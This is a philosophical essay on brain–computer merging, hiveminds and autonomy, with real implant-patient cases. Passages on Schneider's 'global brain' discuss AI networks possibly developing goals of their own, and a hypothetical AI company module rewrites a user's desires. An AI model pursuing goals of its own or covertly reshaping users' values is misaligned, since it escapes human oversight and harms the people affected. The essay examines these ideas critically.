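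Even if Parfit was right, his reasoning doesn't support fusion. He argued in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) that when the connections within a life grow weak, a later self may deserve less punishment for an earlier self's crime and be less bound by its promises. Parfit (1986) also extended separateness to the stages of a single life, so that comfort in old age might not make up for hardship in youth, just as another person's comfort wouldn't. Both arguments make one life look more like several, and neither gives a reason to combine different people's lives. Parfit changed his outlook by thinking about identity, so anyone he persuades can care more about strangers without being connected to them by a machine.

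Much the same applies to the Buddhist teaching of no-self. Danaher and Petersen rely on the philosopher Monima Chadha's account of the Abhidharma tradition, which rejects both a self that persists through a life story and a self that owns its actions. Abhidharma thinkers regard attachment to the self as a source of greed, pride, jealousy, anxiety and suffering, and they want people to understand themselves differently. If they are right that nobody has a self, a hivemind wouldn't have one either, and it might become as attached to the illusion as any human. Danaher and Petersen warn against pushing the teaching too far, since belief in individuals also supports virtues such as responsibility, courage and charity.

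### Does one body need one self?

Some of Parfit's critics accept that identity is not a deep fact but deny that people can do without it. Christine Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), imagines a person whose two brain halves disagree and send the limbs conflicting orders. The person can do nothing useful until the halves agree. Korsgaard cites a real case in which a man with a split brain tried to hug his wife with one hand and push her away with the other. Each person has only one body to act with, so the parts of their mind must reach a single decision.

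Korsgaard adds that choosing requires a single point of view. People deciding what to do think of themselves as something over and above their desires that chooses between them, rather than just waiting to see which desire is strongest. Careers, friendships and even healthy habits also take time, so anyone pursuing them has to treat their future self as the same agent. In her view, people are unified because they have lives to lead, and this unity doesn't require a soul or other hidden fact.

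Danaher and Petersen reply that Korsgaard's argument depends on present technology. Korsgaard does say that the human body is the basic kind of agent only "as things stand", and that different technology might change this. But she calls that possibility "neither here nor there", because whatever acts and lives must still be unified. A hivemind with a thousand bodies would have to settle its conflicts too. Her argument therefore explains why human beings need to be unified but doesn't show that they should stay separate.

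A complete merger seems hard to live with. Zohny and Savulescu point out that a merged mind with bodies in two places might be unable to get around. If one stream of attention has to manage one body crossing a busy road and another frying onions, an accident seems likely. If each body has its own attention and makes its own quick decisions, something like two agents remains.

Danaher and Petersen also argue that some people already manage without a strong sense of a lasting self. The philosopher Galen Strawson describes himself as a succession of short-lived selves with no story connecting them. If he is right about his own experience, people can live without thinking of their lives as a single narrative. But his testimony is about how the moments of his life connect, and doesn't suggest that he has trouble telling himself from other people. He has also written a series of essays on the subject,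 which takes the kind of planning that Korsgaard has in mind.

Tim Christie's 2009 paper "Natural Separateness" defends the moral importance of separateness more directly. Each human being has their own history and body, and most can plan for their own future. Christie thinks a moral theory for humans has to respect these facts, whether or not they are deep. National borders are a useful comparison because, as Danaher notes in the 2018 post, they exist only by convention yet matter a great deal.

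Christie tests the idea by imagining creatures who are less separate than humans. The "mergers" are just like humans, except that when two unattached ones come close, they shake hands uncontrollably and their hands fuse for several years. If someone tickles the joined hand, both laugh. Each keeps their own desires and can obstruct the other. Danaher concludes that a merger couldn't promise anything without the partner's cooperation, and that it would be unjust to imprison one for what the other had done before they joined. Christie then imagines a "collective" with many bodies and one common mind, in which each member feels every other member's pain. He finds it hard even to imagine what morality would be like for such beings.

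These cases show that much of human morality depends on people being separate, but not that the collective's morality would be worse than ours. Danaher also doubts that the mergers would need a radically new morality, since conjoined twins already face some of the same problems and existing moral practices have adapted to accommodate them. But Christie's difficulty is also a problem for the hivemind's defenders, because if people can't imagine life in the collective well enough to condemn it, they can't imagine it well enough to recommend it either. Danaher and Petersen try to avoid this problem by appealing to goods that people already recognise, so it matters a great deal whether intimacy and altruism would survive a complete merger.

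### The history of putting the group first

Danaher and Petersen consider the objection that people have tried something like this before. Communist regimes treated the group as more important than its members, and they sacrificed millions of people, mismanaged their economies and stifled innovation.

Danaher and Petersen reply that communists wanted to end capitalism and bring about equality, not to create a group mind, and that they tolerated terrible sacrifices because they believed a utopia was coming. Danaher and Petersen present the hivemind as one good option among many and would not force anyone to join. They also suggest that earlier attempts to unify people may have failed because those involved couldn't stop being individuals, an obstacle that technology might remove.

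The difference in aims does matter for a complete hivemind, which would have no separate members left to sacrifice. It is less reassuring about the earlier stages. A half-formed hivemind would still contain people with their own interests, while the whole was beginning to count for more than they did. Leaders of collectivist states sacrificed people under just those conditions, and good intentions at the outset did not prevent it.

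The suggestion about technology is more worrying than Danaher and Petersen acknowledge. If earlier regimes failed partly because their subjects went on caring about their own lives, that concern also gave them a reason to resist. A technology that removed it could make a bad collective last as easily as a good one.

### Could a larger individual replace the smaller ones?

Danaher and Petersen's boldest reply is that hiveminds and individualism may be compatible. The philosopher Carol Rovane has long argued that a group of people can itself be a person, and Korsgaard agrees that "there are agents of different sizes in the world". If they are right, a hivemind would be a very large individual that could have projects, take responsibility and govern itself. Danaher and Petersen conclude that many of the values people attach to individuals need not be lost, because they would pass to the hivemind.

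Suppose that is right, and that a thousand people fuse into one admirable individual. It would have autonomy and a life of its own, but there used to be a thousand such lives. If the thousand were all novelists, the new mind might write better books than any of them, but it would be only one author. It could be friends with other minds, if there were any, but the friendships among the original thousand would be over.

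The new mind might have a happier life than any of the people who merged to form it, but Sebo asks how to add up happiness when minds connect. If two minds have access to the very same pleasure, an observer could count it once or twice. Sebo leans towards once, though he allows that each mind might take further pleasure in having it. If he is right, giving a thousand people the same joy through a link doesn't by itself produce a thousand times as much joy. Connecting minds could increase or reduce total happiness, and Sebo leaves open which is more likely.

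Sebo also thinks that parts, wholes and groups can all matter morally at the same time, so a larger individual needn't replace the smaller ones. He rejects the view, held by many philosophers, that two minds stop owing each other the duties of separate people once they are closely enough connected. If a person's "day-self" wants to stay sober and their "night-self" wants to go out drinking, he thinks the two should look for a compromise, and that the day-self may use force only as a last resort. Two people joined by a brain link would have at least as strong a claim to be consulted as these two selves, who share a body and a past.

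## Would a merged person still govern their own life?

People who merge with machines might stay separate from one another and still lose control of their lives. Ines, a hypothetical user, has a module in her brain that an AI company made and can update over the internet. At first the module suggests options. When her quarrelsome brother invites her to dinner, a polite excuse comes to mind, and she can use it or ignore it. After an update, the module also filters what she notices, so she tends to overlook his messages. The company, which has found that calmer customers renew their subscriptions, then updates the module again to adjust what she wants. Ines no longer wants to see her brother, and when she thinks about the change, she is glad of it.

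No such module exists, and Neuralink's current implant could not do any of this because it only reads signals from the brain. The case is still useful because theories of autonomy that give the same answers about ordinary life differ about Ines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes two requirements that such theories often include. One is competence, such as the ability to reason and control oneself. The other is authenticity, meaning the desires and values someone acts on are in some sense their own. Ines can still reason and keep to her plans, so the dispute is mainly about whether her new indifference to her brother is really hers.

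### Five accounts of self-government

Harry Frankfurt's hierarchical account starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. On this account, people govern themselves when they act on desires that they want to act on and wholeheartedly identify with. An addict who acts on a craving he hates does not govern himself, but an addict who has no objection to his craving does, even if he could not resist it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains. The origin of his approval doesn't matter, nor does whether it is reasonable.

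Frankfurt was writing about free will, and other philosophers adapted his account to autonomy. Frankfurt later required only that people be satisfied with their motives, meaning that they feel no "restlessness or resistance", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*. Gerald Dworkin, who had held a similar view, dropped the requirement that people identify with their desires. He instead required that they be able to ask whether they do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*.

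John Christman and Alfred Mele think it also matters how a person came to have a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes two versions of Christman's historical account. In the earlier one, a desire is authentic if the person did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to it. In the later one, it is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting critically on how it arose. Mele objects to processes that instill values by bypassing people's capacity to assess them.

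Other philosophers, including John Martin Fischer, Mark Ravizza and Susan Wolf, ask how well people respond to reasons. On a reasons-responsive account, people govern themselves only if their motives would respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what they are doing. A driver who would keep going even if he saw that the bridge ahead had collapsed does not govern himself in this sense, however much he wants to drive.

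Relational accounts of autonomy, which Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected in a 2000 book of essays, emphasise a person's relationships with other people. Some say these relationships affect autonomy causally, because parents, partners and friends can build up or destroy the self-respect and self-trust that people need to form their own views. Others treat social conditions as part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana, for example, holds that autonomous people must have actual power over the important choices in their lives, so an enslaved person lacks autonomy no matter how clearly they think.

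Philip Pettit's account concerns freedom, which he takes to depend on the power others have over a person and not on where the person's desires came from. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit 2024) defines freedom as not being subject to another's will, even a benevolent one. Pettit asks readers to picture a row of open doors and a doorkeeper who could shut any of them at will. Someone who walks through a door does so only because the doorkeeper allows it. Pettit calls the doorkeeper's power "standby" control. A kindly slave owner has it too, so the slave is unfree even if the owner never interferes.

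### One module, five verdicts

The table applies each account to the three things Ines's module does, and then to the company's ability to change the module remotely.

| Account | Suggests options | Filters what she notices | Changes what she wants, and she approves | Company can update it remotely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical (Frankfurt, Dworkin) | Autonomous if she endorses the desire she acts on | Autonomous, since she endorses her desires | Autonomous for Frankfurt; for Dworkin, only if she can still question the desire | No problem unless an update gives her a desire she rejects |
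| Historical (Christman, Mele) | Autonomous | Autonomous unless the filter shapes her desires in ways she would have resisted | Not autonomous if she would have resisted, or if the change bypassed her judgement | Each new desire needs its own test |
| Reasons-responsive (Fischer and Ravizza, Wolf) | Autonomous, perhaps more than before | Less autonomous if it hides good reasons | Depends on whether good reasons could still move her to see her brother | A problem only if updates make her less responsive to reasons |
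| Relational (Mackenzie and Stoljar, Oshana) | Autonomous if she still trusts her own judgement | Less autonomous if it weakens that trust or cuts her off from others | Doubtful, especially if she now defers to the module in everything | For Oshana, not autonomous if the company has the real power over her major choices |
| Non-domination (Pettit) | Free if she can refuse at no cost | Unfree if the company controls the filter | Unfree if the company controls the change | Unfree, even if the company never sends an update |

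The accounts largely agree about suggestions that Ines can recognise as suggestions. A chatbot's suggestion appears on a screen, but the excuse for avoiding her brother just comes to mind. If she cannot tell the module's ideas from her own, she cannot decide how far to trust them. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined "midtended" for thinking that a person and a generative AI do jointly, which lies between work that people direct from within and processes that extend beyond them.

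The accounts differ on whether the filter is a problem. Ines endorses every desire that moves her, so on Frankfurt's account nothing is wrong. The filter may be a serious problem on a reasons-responsive account, because she might miss a message that her brother was ill, which would be a good reason to visit him. Pettit thinks that misleading someone about whether an option is available hinders their choice even if they would not have taken it, so hiding an invitation that Ines would have declined would still reduce her freedom.

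Changing Ines's desires raises an odd problem for Pettit. He lists three ways to interfere with a choice: removing an option, replacing it with a penalized version, and misrepresenting it. The last update does none of these. Ines knows that she could visit her brother and that nobody would stop her. The company doesn't need to block an option if it can decide which one she wants. Pettit's definition still seems to cover the case, since her choice now depends on the company's will, but the image of the doorkeeper no longer fits.

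### When the implanted desire is welcome

The accounts disagree most when Ines wholeheartedly approves of what the module has done to her. Philosophers have long used a similar case against Frankfurt, in which a hypnotist implants both a desire and higher-order approval of it. The victim would pass Frankfurt's test but doesn't seem autonomous. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele describes two philosophy professors. Ann is driven by her own long-held values. Beth was more relaxed about work until their dean had brainwashers secretly give her values like Ann's, and she now endorses her new life as sincerely as Ann endorses hers. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, although a psychologist who examined them after the brainwashing might find no relevant difference.

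This objection is more serious for merger than for ordinary life. People who approve of their own ambition have usually had years to develop doubts about it, so their approval is some evidence that the ambition is theirs. If a company could write both the ambition and the approval, this evidence would be worthless. Asking Ines whether she approves of her approval would not help, because the company could have written that too. Critics of hierarchical accounts had already objected that each level of endorsement needs a further one to support it.

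Christman's later test has a similar weakness. If Ines reflects on how she came to feel indifferent to her brother, she will not feel alienated, because the module has made her glad of the change. His earlier test does better, since it asks whether she would have resisted the change while it was happening. If she still loved her brother then, she probably would have. But a company could make her a little less attached to him and a little more trusting of the module, and repeat this every month, so that she would not have resisted any single step.

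Paul Benson has made much the same objection with an everyday example. A successful 18-year-old student feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look", and spends a lot of time and money trying to get it. She has absorbed the fashion industry's standards so deeply that she might not have resisted them even if she had watched herself acquire them. Christman can answer that autonomy also requires competent reflection. That is right, but his account then depends mostly on competence, so he has to explain which influences make reflection incompetent.

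A reasons-responsive account gives a clearer answer because someone could check that answer. Suppose Ines's brother apologises for years of quarrelling and asks for her help. If she could take this as a reason to see him again, her indifference resembles an ordinary change of heart. But if nothing he did could persuade her, the module has taken away a choice, even though she does not miss it.

This account permits too much. A company might secretly remove a customer's racial prejudice and leave her better at responding to reasons than before. She would be a better person, and perhaps more capable of governing herself from then on, but she would not have made that change herself. Historical accounts and Pettit's explain why this would be wrong. The company would have altered her values without asking her, and it could do so again for a worse purpose.

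One version of the module could meet the conditions of all five accounts. Suppose Ines wants to stop smoking, understands how the module would weaken her craving, and keeps control of the device afterwards. She endorses the change, she chose how it came about, and she can now respond to reasons that the craving used to override. She still trusts her own judgement, and nobody else has power over her. Changing one's desires by machine is therefore not always a loss of autonomy, and on most of these accounts it could be a gain.

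### Being someone else's design

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), Jürgen Habermas raised a related worry about genetic engineering. He argued that if parents chose a child's traits to suit their own plans, the child might grow up unable to see themselves as the sole author of their life. The parents' intentions would be part of the child's body, and the child would never have had a chance to object. Habermas also thought this would upset the equality between people, because the child could never swap roles with the person who designed them. He accepted interventions that prevent serious disease, since parents can presume the child would agree to those.

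An obvious reply is that upbringing also shapes people without their consent. Nobody chooses their parents, their first language or the religion they grow up with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that everything people do is a response to circumstances they can't control. If unchosen influences destroyed autonomy, no one would have any. Some philosophers, such as Derk Pereboom, accept roughly that conclusion and think cases of mind control draw attention to it. But anyone who accepts it can't single out merging with machines as a threat to autonomy.

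Habermas anticipated this reply. Parents bring up children largely by talking to them, so a child can argue back and later reject what they learned, which isn't possible with a gene. This difference is real, but whether a child can resist an influence doesn't depend only on whether it is genetic. A child whose parents selected genes for musical talent can still refuse to practise. On the other hand, Susan Wolf imagines JoJo, who has thoroughly absorbed the values of his father, a sadistic tyrant. Wolf thinks JoJo's upbringing has destroyed his ability to tell right from wrong, and that he is neither free nor responsible. So what matters most is whether someone can later question an influence and change their mind about it.

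By that standard, Ines is better off than Habermas's child in that she was an adult when she got the module and may have agreed to it. She is worse off in that the company can go on revising her for as long as she has the module, whereas genetic design happens once and most parents eventually stop raising their children. If she comes to resent what the company has done, it could remove her resentment in the next update.

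### Is the module part of Ines?

So far Ines and the module have appeared as two separate things, one influencing the other. Defenders of merger can reject that picture by appealing to the extended mind, an idea Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. They imagined two people going to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street. Otto, whose memory is impaired, looks up the address in a notebook he relies on. As *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind* recounts, Clark and Chalmers credit both of them with a standing belief about where the museum is, though Otto's is partly in his notebook.

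Their argument depends on what they call the parity principle, which *Shifting boundaries, extended minds* sets out. Under this principle, something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that people would readily call thinking had it happened inside the head. The principle doesn't require the notebook to work the same way as brain tissue.

If they are right, a well-integrated module is part of the person who uses it, so relying on it isn't obedience. Nobody thinks that Inga obeys her hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. When the module supplies Ines with a name or an idea, she is arguably using her own mind.

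Critics such as Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that notebooks and laptops are not integrated closely enough with the brain. Schneider (2024) argues in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* that this objection is weaker against implants. She doubts that using a laptop extends a person's mind, but she discusses Clark's example of Diva, a woman who loses the ability to do division after brain damage and regains it with a silicon chip. The chip seems to be part of how Diva thinks. Schneider adds that such a device could in principle sit outside the body and communicate with the brain wirelessly. She gives the example of Theodore Berger's artificial hippocampus, whose electrodes, as far as she knows, currently connect to a processor outside the body.

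Even if the module really is part of Ines's mind, it doesn't follow that she governs herself when she acts on what it does. Frankfurt's unwilling addict does not govern himself when he gives in to his craving against his own judgement, even though the craving is entirely inside his own brain and involves no chip.

Making something part of a person's mind also doesn't determine who controls it. Imagine that someone sneaks into Otto's room every night and rewrites a page of his notebook. If the notebook is part of his mind, the intruder has changed his beliefs without his noticing. That is worse than giving him bad information, which is all the intruder would have done if the notebook were only a tool. New Scientist describes a similar effect, on a small scale, in a 2019 study at the University of Waterloo in Canada. Volunteers typed out a list of words to help them remember it. When the researchers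 slipped in an extra word, the volunteers were highly confident that it had been on the list all along. The experiment involved lists of words, not values, so it shows only that people can fail to notice changes to a record they trust.

Otto also writes his own notebook, and it does nothing until he opens it, whereas an AI model can start a line of thought. *The synthetic position* similarly distinguishes earlier technologies that stored information for people from a language model that takes part in a conversation. Ines's module is even less like a notebook, because the company can change what the module contains and the module can change her.

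The extended-mind reply answers the claim that depending on a machine is in itself a kind of servitude, since Otto's dependence on his notebook is no more servile than Inga's dependence on her memory. But if the reply is right, outside control of the machine is more serious, because the better integrated the module is, the more the company's power over it becomes power over Ines.

### Who controls the module?

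Even if Ines legally owned the module, the company would still decide what it did to her if the device ran only the company's software and she could not refuse updates. She would be freer if a hospital owned the hardware but nobody could change the module without her agreement. Pettit says that people are dominated to the extent that someone else can interfere with their choices with little difficulty or danger. Independent audits and heavy fines would therefore reduce but not end the company's domination of Ines.

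The company could also control her without changing her desires. Suppose she relies on the module for her memory, and the company's terms allow it to disconnect customers who criticise it. In Pettit's terms, the company has replaced the option of speaking freely with the option of speaking freely and losing her memory. According to New Scientist, Clark similarly worries that people who extend their minds into generative AI and other online services become vulnerable if a power cut or a cyberattack makes those services unavailable.

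Banning updates would not solve the problem, because nobody could then repair security flaws in the software. Erler and Müller warn that someone malicious could hijack a brain–computer interface and harm its user or other people. Someone probably has to be able to change the software, and the difficulty is stopping them from using that power as they please.

In an example of Pettit's, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return them without 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob has power over Andrea, but he does not dominate her, because he has to follow her instructions. The company could hold the controls of Ines's module on similar terms, making only the changes she had asked for, and only after a delay in which she could change her mind.

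But Bob can't use the keys to change what Andrea wants. A module that adjusts desires could make Ines ask for the updates the company would like to sell her, so her instructions would no longer protect her. To be safe, she would need either a module that couldn't alter her attitudes towards the module itself, or an independent person who had to approve any change the company made to her desires. That person would also have some power over her, so they would need to be held to known rules.

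Uploaded people would be more vulnerable than Ines, who might at least have a surgeon remove the module. Whoever ran an uploaded person's computer could pause them, copy them or edit their memories. On Pettit's account, uploaded people would be unfree even if the operator was kind and never did any of these things.

Some critics think even a benevolent operator would threaten people's autonomy. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an artificial general intelligence that acts in humanity's best interests and makes better decisions than people do. Anyone who overruled it would get worse results, so people would gradually leave their choices to it and forget how to make them. Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who cannot make them in their own best interests.

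Taking good advice isn't in itself a loss of autonomy. A patient who follows a doctor's recommendation has judged that the doctor knows best and can change doctors, whereas someone under a conservatorship can't simply dismiss the guardian. Krook is more persuasive about the loss of skill, because a right to dismiss the machine is little use to people who can no longer manage without it. Krook's assumption that no reward could make up for losing autonomy is harder to accept. As the philosopher Marilyn Friedman points out, people care about other things too, and may knowingly rank their future autonomy below them.

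### Could people become parts of a global brain?

Otto uses his notebook, and Ines uses her module, but a machine might also use people. Clark holds that human thinking stays centred on the living organism even when it extends beyond the body. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges this and suggests that the internet makes a reverse arrangement possible, in which a machine's thinking extends into human beings. Schneider develops a version of this idea on a planetary scale. Her Global Brain Argument has four premises:

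1. AI continues to get smarter until there are one or more "hyperintelligent" systems.
2. At least one of these is a global brain. It has an integrated presence across the internet, includes or cooperates with leading apps and search engines, and adapts as a whole, much as an economy does.
3. People become "dynamical nodes" of the global brain, which means that they both send it information and receive feedback from it.
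4. If the first three premises are true, these "wired in" people are part of a global brain.

She concludes that wired-in people become part of a global brain, even if they are connected by a phone rather than an implant. She does not claim that the global brain would be conscious.

Schneider thinks the first premise is already true. She counts an AI as hyperintelligent if it outdoes humans at everything, or if it is a "savant" that far exceeds them in some ways and has serious deficits in others. She considers today's language models savants. She also accepts the third premise. Social media users supply data, and algorithms respond by choosing what to show them next. In her account, a rapid stream of emotional posts favours quick, emotion-based learning over the slower brain processes that people use to weigh evidence. If so, being a node can already make people less responsive to reasons.

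The second premise is the weakest. Schneider says she has not fully defended it and that it is hard to know whether it is true, though she expects it to become true within five to ten years if current trends continue. She points to companies such as Alphabet, whose services share data and work together, and to Google's roughly 92% share of internet searches. This shows that one company can connect many services and people, but not that the services form a single system with anything like a brain's abilities. She also suggests governments may have secret systems more capable than the public ones, but the fact that nobody can rule this out is not evidence for it.

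The third premise also depends on the second. Someone who scrolls through TikTok is in a feedback loop with its algorithm, but that makes them a node of a global brain only if the algorithm is part of one. Being a node is also a much looser relationship than the word "brain" suggests. Schneider compares the individuals in larger systems to cells, which lost some of their freedom when they formed multicellular organisms. But unlike a cell, which cannot leave the body and live alone, a person can put down a phone, even if their job makes this hard to do for long.

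Schneider distinguishes a "leashed in" global brain, which an organisation controls, from an "autonomous" one, which has developed goals of its own. She thinks an autonomous one could emerge because competing companies build AI systems that then interact in ways none of them planned. Studying each system separately, she writes, would be like "focusing on a single bird to explain flocking behavior". One of her examples is an OpenAI experiment in which teams of AI agents playing hide-and-seek began to stockpile objects to gain an advantage. The tactic was unexpected, but the agents were still trying to win the game the researchers had given them, so the experiment is weak evidence that networks of AI systems will develop new goals.

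The two kinds of global brain would threaten self-government differently. Being a node of a leashed global brain would be much like having Ines's module, with an organisation in place of the company. An autonomous one fits Pettit's account less easily, because he thinks only agents, such as people and organisations, can dominate anyone. Impersonal forces can limit people's choices or leave them at the mercy of others, but they have no will to impose. Schneider calls an autonomous global brain "agential" because it would act independently, but she says it would not need beliefs or desires to do so. If it had no will, its nodes might not be dominated, yet still have little say in how they lived.

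People who were nodes of a global brain might also find it hard to know what was influencing them. Schneider expects that even specialists would struggle to say where such a network began and ended, since several networks could use the same app for different purposes. Unlike Ines, who knows which company made her module, these people might not know whose updates to refuse.

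## What do people with brain implants report about control and selfhood?

Nobody has a module like Ines's, but at least 200,000 people had a neural implant by 2021, according to Kenneally's *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* (2021). Researchers have asked some of them whether they feel in control of their lives and whether they still feel like the same person. Their answers are the closest real evidence about merging, but these patients wanted to relieve an illness or regain a lost ability, and none of their devices joins minds or rewrites values.

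### An implant that predicted seizures

NeuroVista, a Seattle company, made the implant most like an AI adviser and tested it in Australia in the early 2010s on fifteen people whose epilepsy did not respond to drugs. Surgeons laid 16 electrodes on the surface of the brain and ran wires under the skin to a transmitter in the chest. Software learned which patterns of brain activity came before each patient's seizures. A hand-held unit then warned the patient with light and sound, so that they could take medication or get somewhere safe. The implant recorded brain activity but did not stimulate the brain, so apart from the effects of surgery, it could change how patients thought only by giving them information.

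For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the fifteen patients, five in person for about an hour each and one by email. Four said the device gave them more confidence or control. One of the four, who took up activities such as cricket, said he could "push on and do what I wanted to do". A fifth patient ignored the warnings. The sixth said the device made her feel she had no control over what she was going to do.

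The interviews can show only whether patients felt in control, not whether they were. Kenneally reports that the device was remarkably effective for three of the ten patients who completed the trial, so at least one of the four who gained confidence seems to have gained it from a device that worked less well.

Rita Leggett, who is evidently Patient 6 in the interviews, had had epilepsy all her life and had once broken her jaw so badly in a fall that surgeons rebuilt it with a piece of her rib. The device gave her about fifteen minutes' notice of a seizure, long enough for medication to work, and her seizures stopped. She could bake and bathe safely and make plans. By most philosophical standards of autonomy, she governed her life better than before. She also came to regard the device as part of herself, and said "with this device I found myself". But she felt that nothing could stop her,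 which Gilbert and colleagues treat as a possible sign of a distorted view of her abilities.

Hannah Galvin, who joined the trial at 22, hated her implant. She had lived for dance until her first major seizure at 16, and had since treated seizures as brief interruptions that had little to do with who she was. The warning light flashed constantly because she was having as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about. She told Kenneally that it felt as if someone else were inside her head. She became depressed and was enormously relieved when surgeons took the implant out. Her story closely matches that of Patient 3, who said she had felt strange only during seizures before the operation but felt "weird all the time" after it.

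Galvin's device gave her accurate information that she did not want and could not escape. Leggett already thought of epilepsy as the main obstacle in her life, so the same kind of warning helped her overcome it. Nobody could have predicted from the device's design alone that Leggett would feel it had completed her and Galvin would feel invaded by it.

The interviewers concluded that only two of the six patients had described a change in their sense of self. *Narrative Devices*, which re-examines the interviews, argues that this takes too narrow a view of how information can affect identity. That seems right, at least for the patients who gained confidence. Someone who starts making plans because a seizure now seems unlikely to ruin them is changing the course of their life, even if they would say they are the same person.

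The study can't show how common either reaction is. It has six participants, all volunteers, and its authors say the findings don't generalise to a larger population. The sample may also over-represent satisfied users. Gilbert, a philosopher at the University of Tasmania, has noticed in several early trials that he sometimes stops hearing from patients whose results were poor.

### What Rita Leggett lost

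NeuroVista ran out of money in 2013, after spending $70 million. With no company left to deal with a dead battery, a broken wire or an infection, Leggett's doctors told her the implant had to come out. Her husband asked whether he could do anything to let her keep it. Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, count the removal as non-voluntary, which is relevant to whether patients should have a right to keep such devices.

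*How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) followed one participant in the trial, evidently Leggett, through interviews over six years. She reported that the implant had made her more capable of acting and given her life more continuity, and that its removal had left her with lasting trauma. The study says she was "robbed" of abilities she had acquired through the device, and calls hers the first reported case of its kind.

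When Kenneally visited her in January 2020, Leggett looked out of the window and wept. "I miss my device," she said. But she still benefited from having had it. Before the trial, seizures had often left her too confused to notice their warning signs. She had since learned to recognise a "flip-floppy" feeling, and she usually takes a pill when she has it. She was seizure-free without the implant. She said that losing it was terrible, but that what she had gained from it was valuable and she would love to have another.

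Her claim to have become one with the machine is harder to interpret than her grief. Cassinadri (2025), in *The Right to Mental Integrity*, takes the claim nearly literally. He argues that her mind and self extended to include the device, because it was closely integrated with her thinking, supported her planning and decisions, and felt to her like part of herself. On that view, the surgeons removed part of her mind. Her testimony fits this view, but an opponent of the extended mind could also explain it by saying that the surgeons took away an extremely useful warning system, and that she mourned it as people mourn many things that are not parts of them.

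Either way, Leggett's case supports one of the critics' fears, that people who merge with machines will depend on whoever maintains them. She lost her implant because investors stopped paying for it. Those involved were sympathetic and let her keep it for as long as they could, and NeuroVista did not manipulate her or threaten to switch it off.

### Does deep brain stimulation change personality?

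Unlike NeuroVista's implant, deep brain stimulation sends electrical pulses into the brain. Doctors have long used it for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, and researchers are testing it for psychiatric conditions. In Science News' *What's it like to live with deep brain stimulation for depression?*, a patient called Jon learns that his electrodes deliver 130 pulses a second, which he calculates is about 22.5 million a day for the two sides of his brain. He says the pulses have kept him alive. A device that can lift a severe depression changes what a person feels able to do, so it is closer than a warning light to the imaginary module that changed what Ines wanted.

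Some reports are alarming. Kenneally describes a 2006 French study of patients two years after otherwise successful operations. It found that 65% had suffered a breakdown in their marriage or relationship and 64% wanted to leave their careers. Their intellect was unchanged, and their anxiety and depression were no worse. One patient felt like an electronic doll, and another compared himself to RoboCop. Other patients grew unusually confident or impulsive. One woman felt fifteen years younger and ruptured a disc trying to lift a pool table. Another walked ten kilometres to an appointment nine days after surgery, and her family told her they grieved for the person she had been.

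Yet when Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen reviewed the research on whether deep brain stimulation changes personality, they found the evidence thin. The French figures aren't proof that it does, because a marriage can break down without either partner's personality changing. Gilbert suspects that some couples had built their relationship around the illness, and that it no longer worked once the symptoms had gone. Researchers would have to compare these patients with others who had recovered by different means to separate the effects of the pulses from those of recovery.

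A patient's attitude before the operation also seems to matter. In an earlier study of 17 people with deep brain stimulators, cited by Gilbert and colleagues, those who had felt most alienated by their illness reported feeling the most estranged from themselves afterwards. Galvin's experience was similar, but 17 people are too few to establish a general rule. The same paper warns that researchers should not claim to predict personality changes solely from the presence of an implant.

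The evidence is too thin to show that stimulation leaves personality unchanged. Asking patients may miss some changes because, as Gilbert and colleagues note, people can become estranged from themselves without noticing. Families may see changes that the patient can't, but they have their own reasons to prefer the person they knew. *Deep Brain Stimulation and the human-machine synthesis* criticizes research for focusing on side effects and supposed changes to the self, and missing the chance to describe how patients experience being joined to a machine.

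Deep brain stimulation has therefore not been shown to commonly give people a new personality, though it is hard to doubt that some patients and their families have experienced a disturbing change. We can't learn much from either point about deliberate control of values, because doctors stimulate a region to relieve tremor or low mood, and any recklessness or restlessness that results is a side effect. No one in these studies deliberately gave a patient a particular conviction.

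### When AI completes a movement

NeuroVista's software gave warnings, and any action was up to the user. Newer interfaces use AI to help carry out the action, because brain signals are often too noisy to control a machine well. With this help, users may complete more tasks but do less of the work themselves.

UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes an experiment with four people who wore EEG caps and had no implants. One of them was paralysed from the waist down. A decoder translated their brain activity into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm, while an AI "copilot" inferred what they were trying to do and helped them do it. The paralysed man's cursor performance was almost four times as good with the copilot, according to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*.

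In one test with the arm, participants had to pick up a block and put it on a target. The supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* gives the number of successful attempts.

| Participant | Without the AI copilot | With the AI copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| First unimpaired participant | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Second unimpaired participant | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
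| Third unimpaired participant | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

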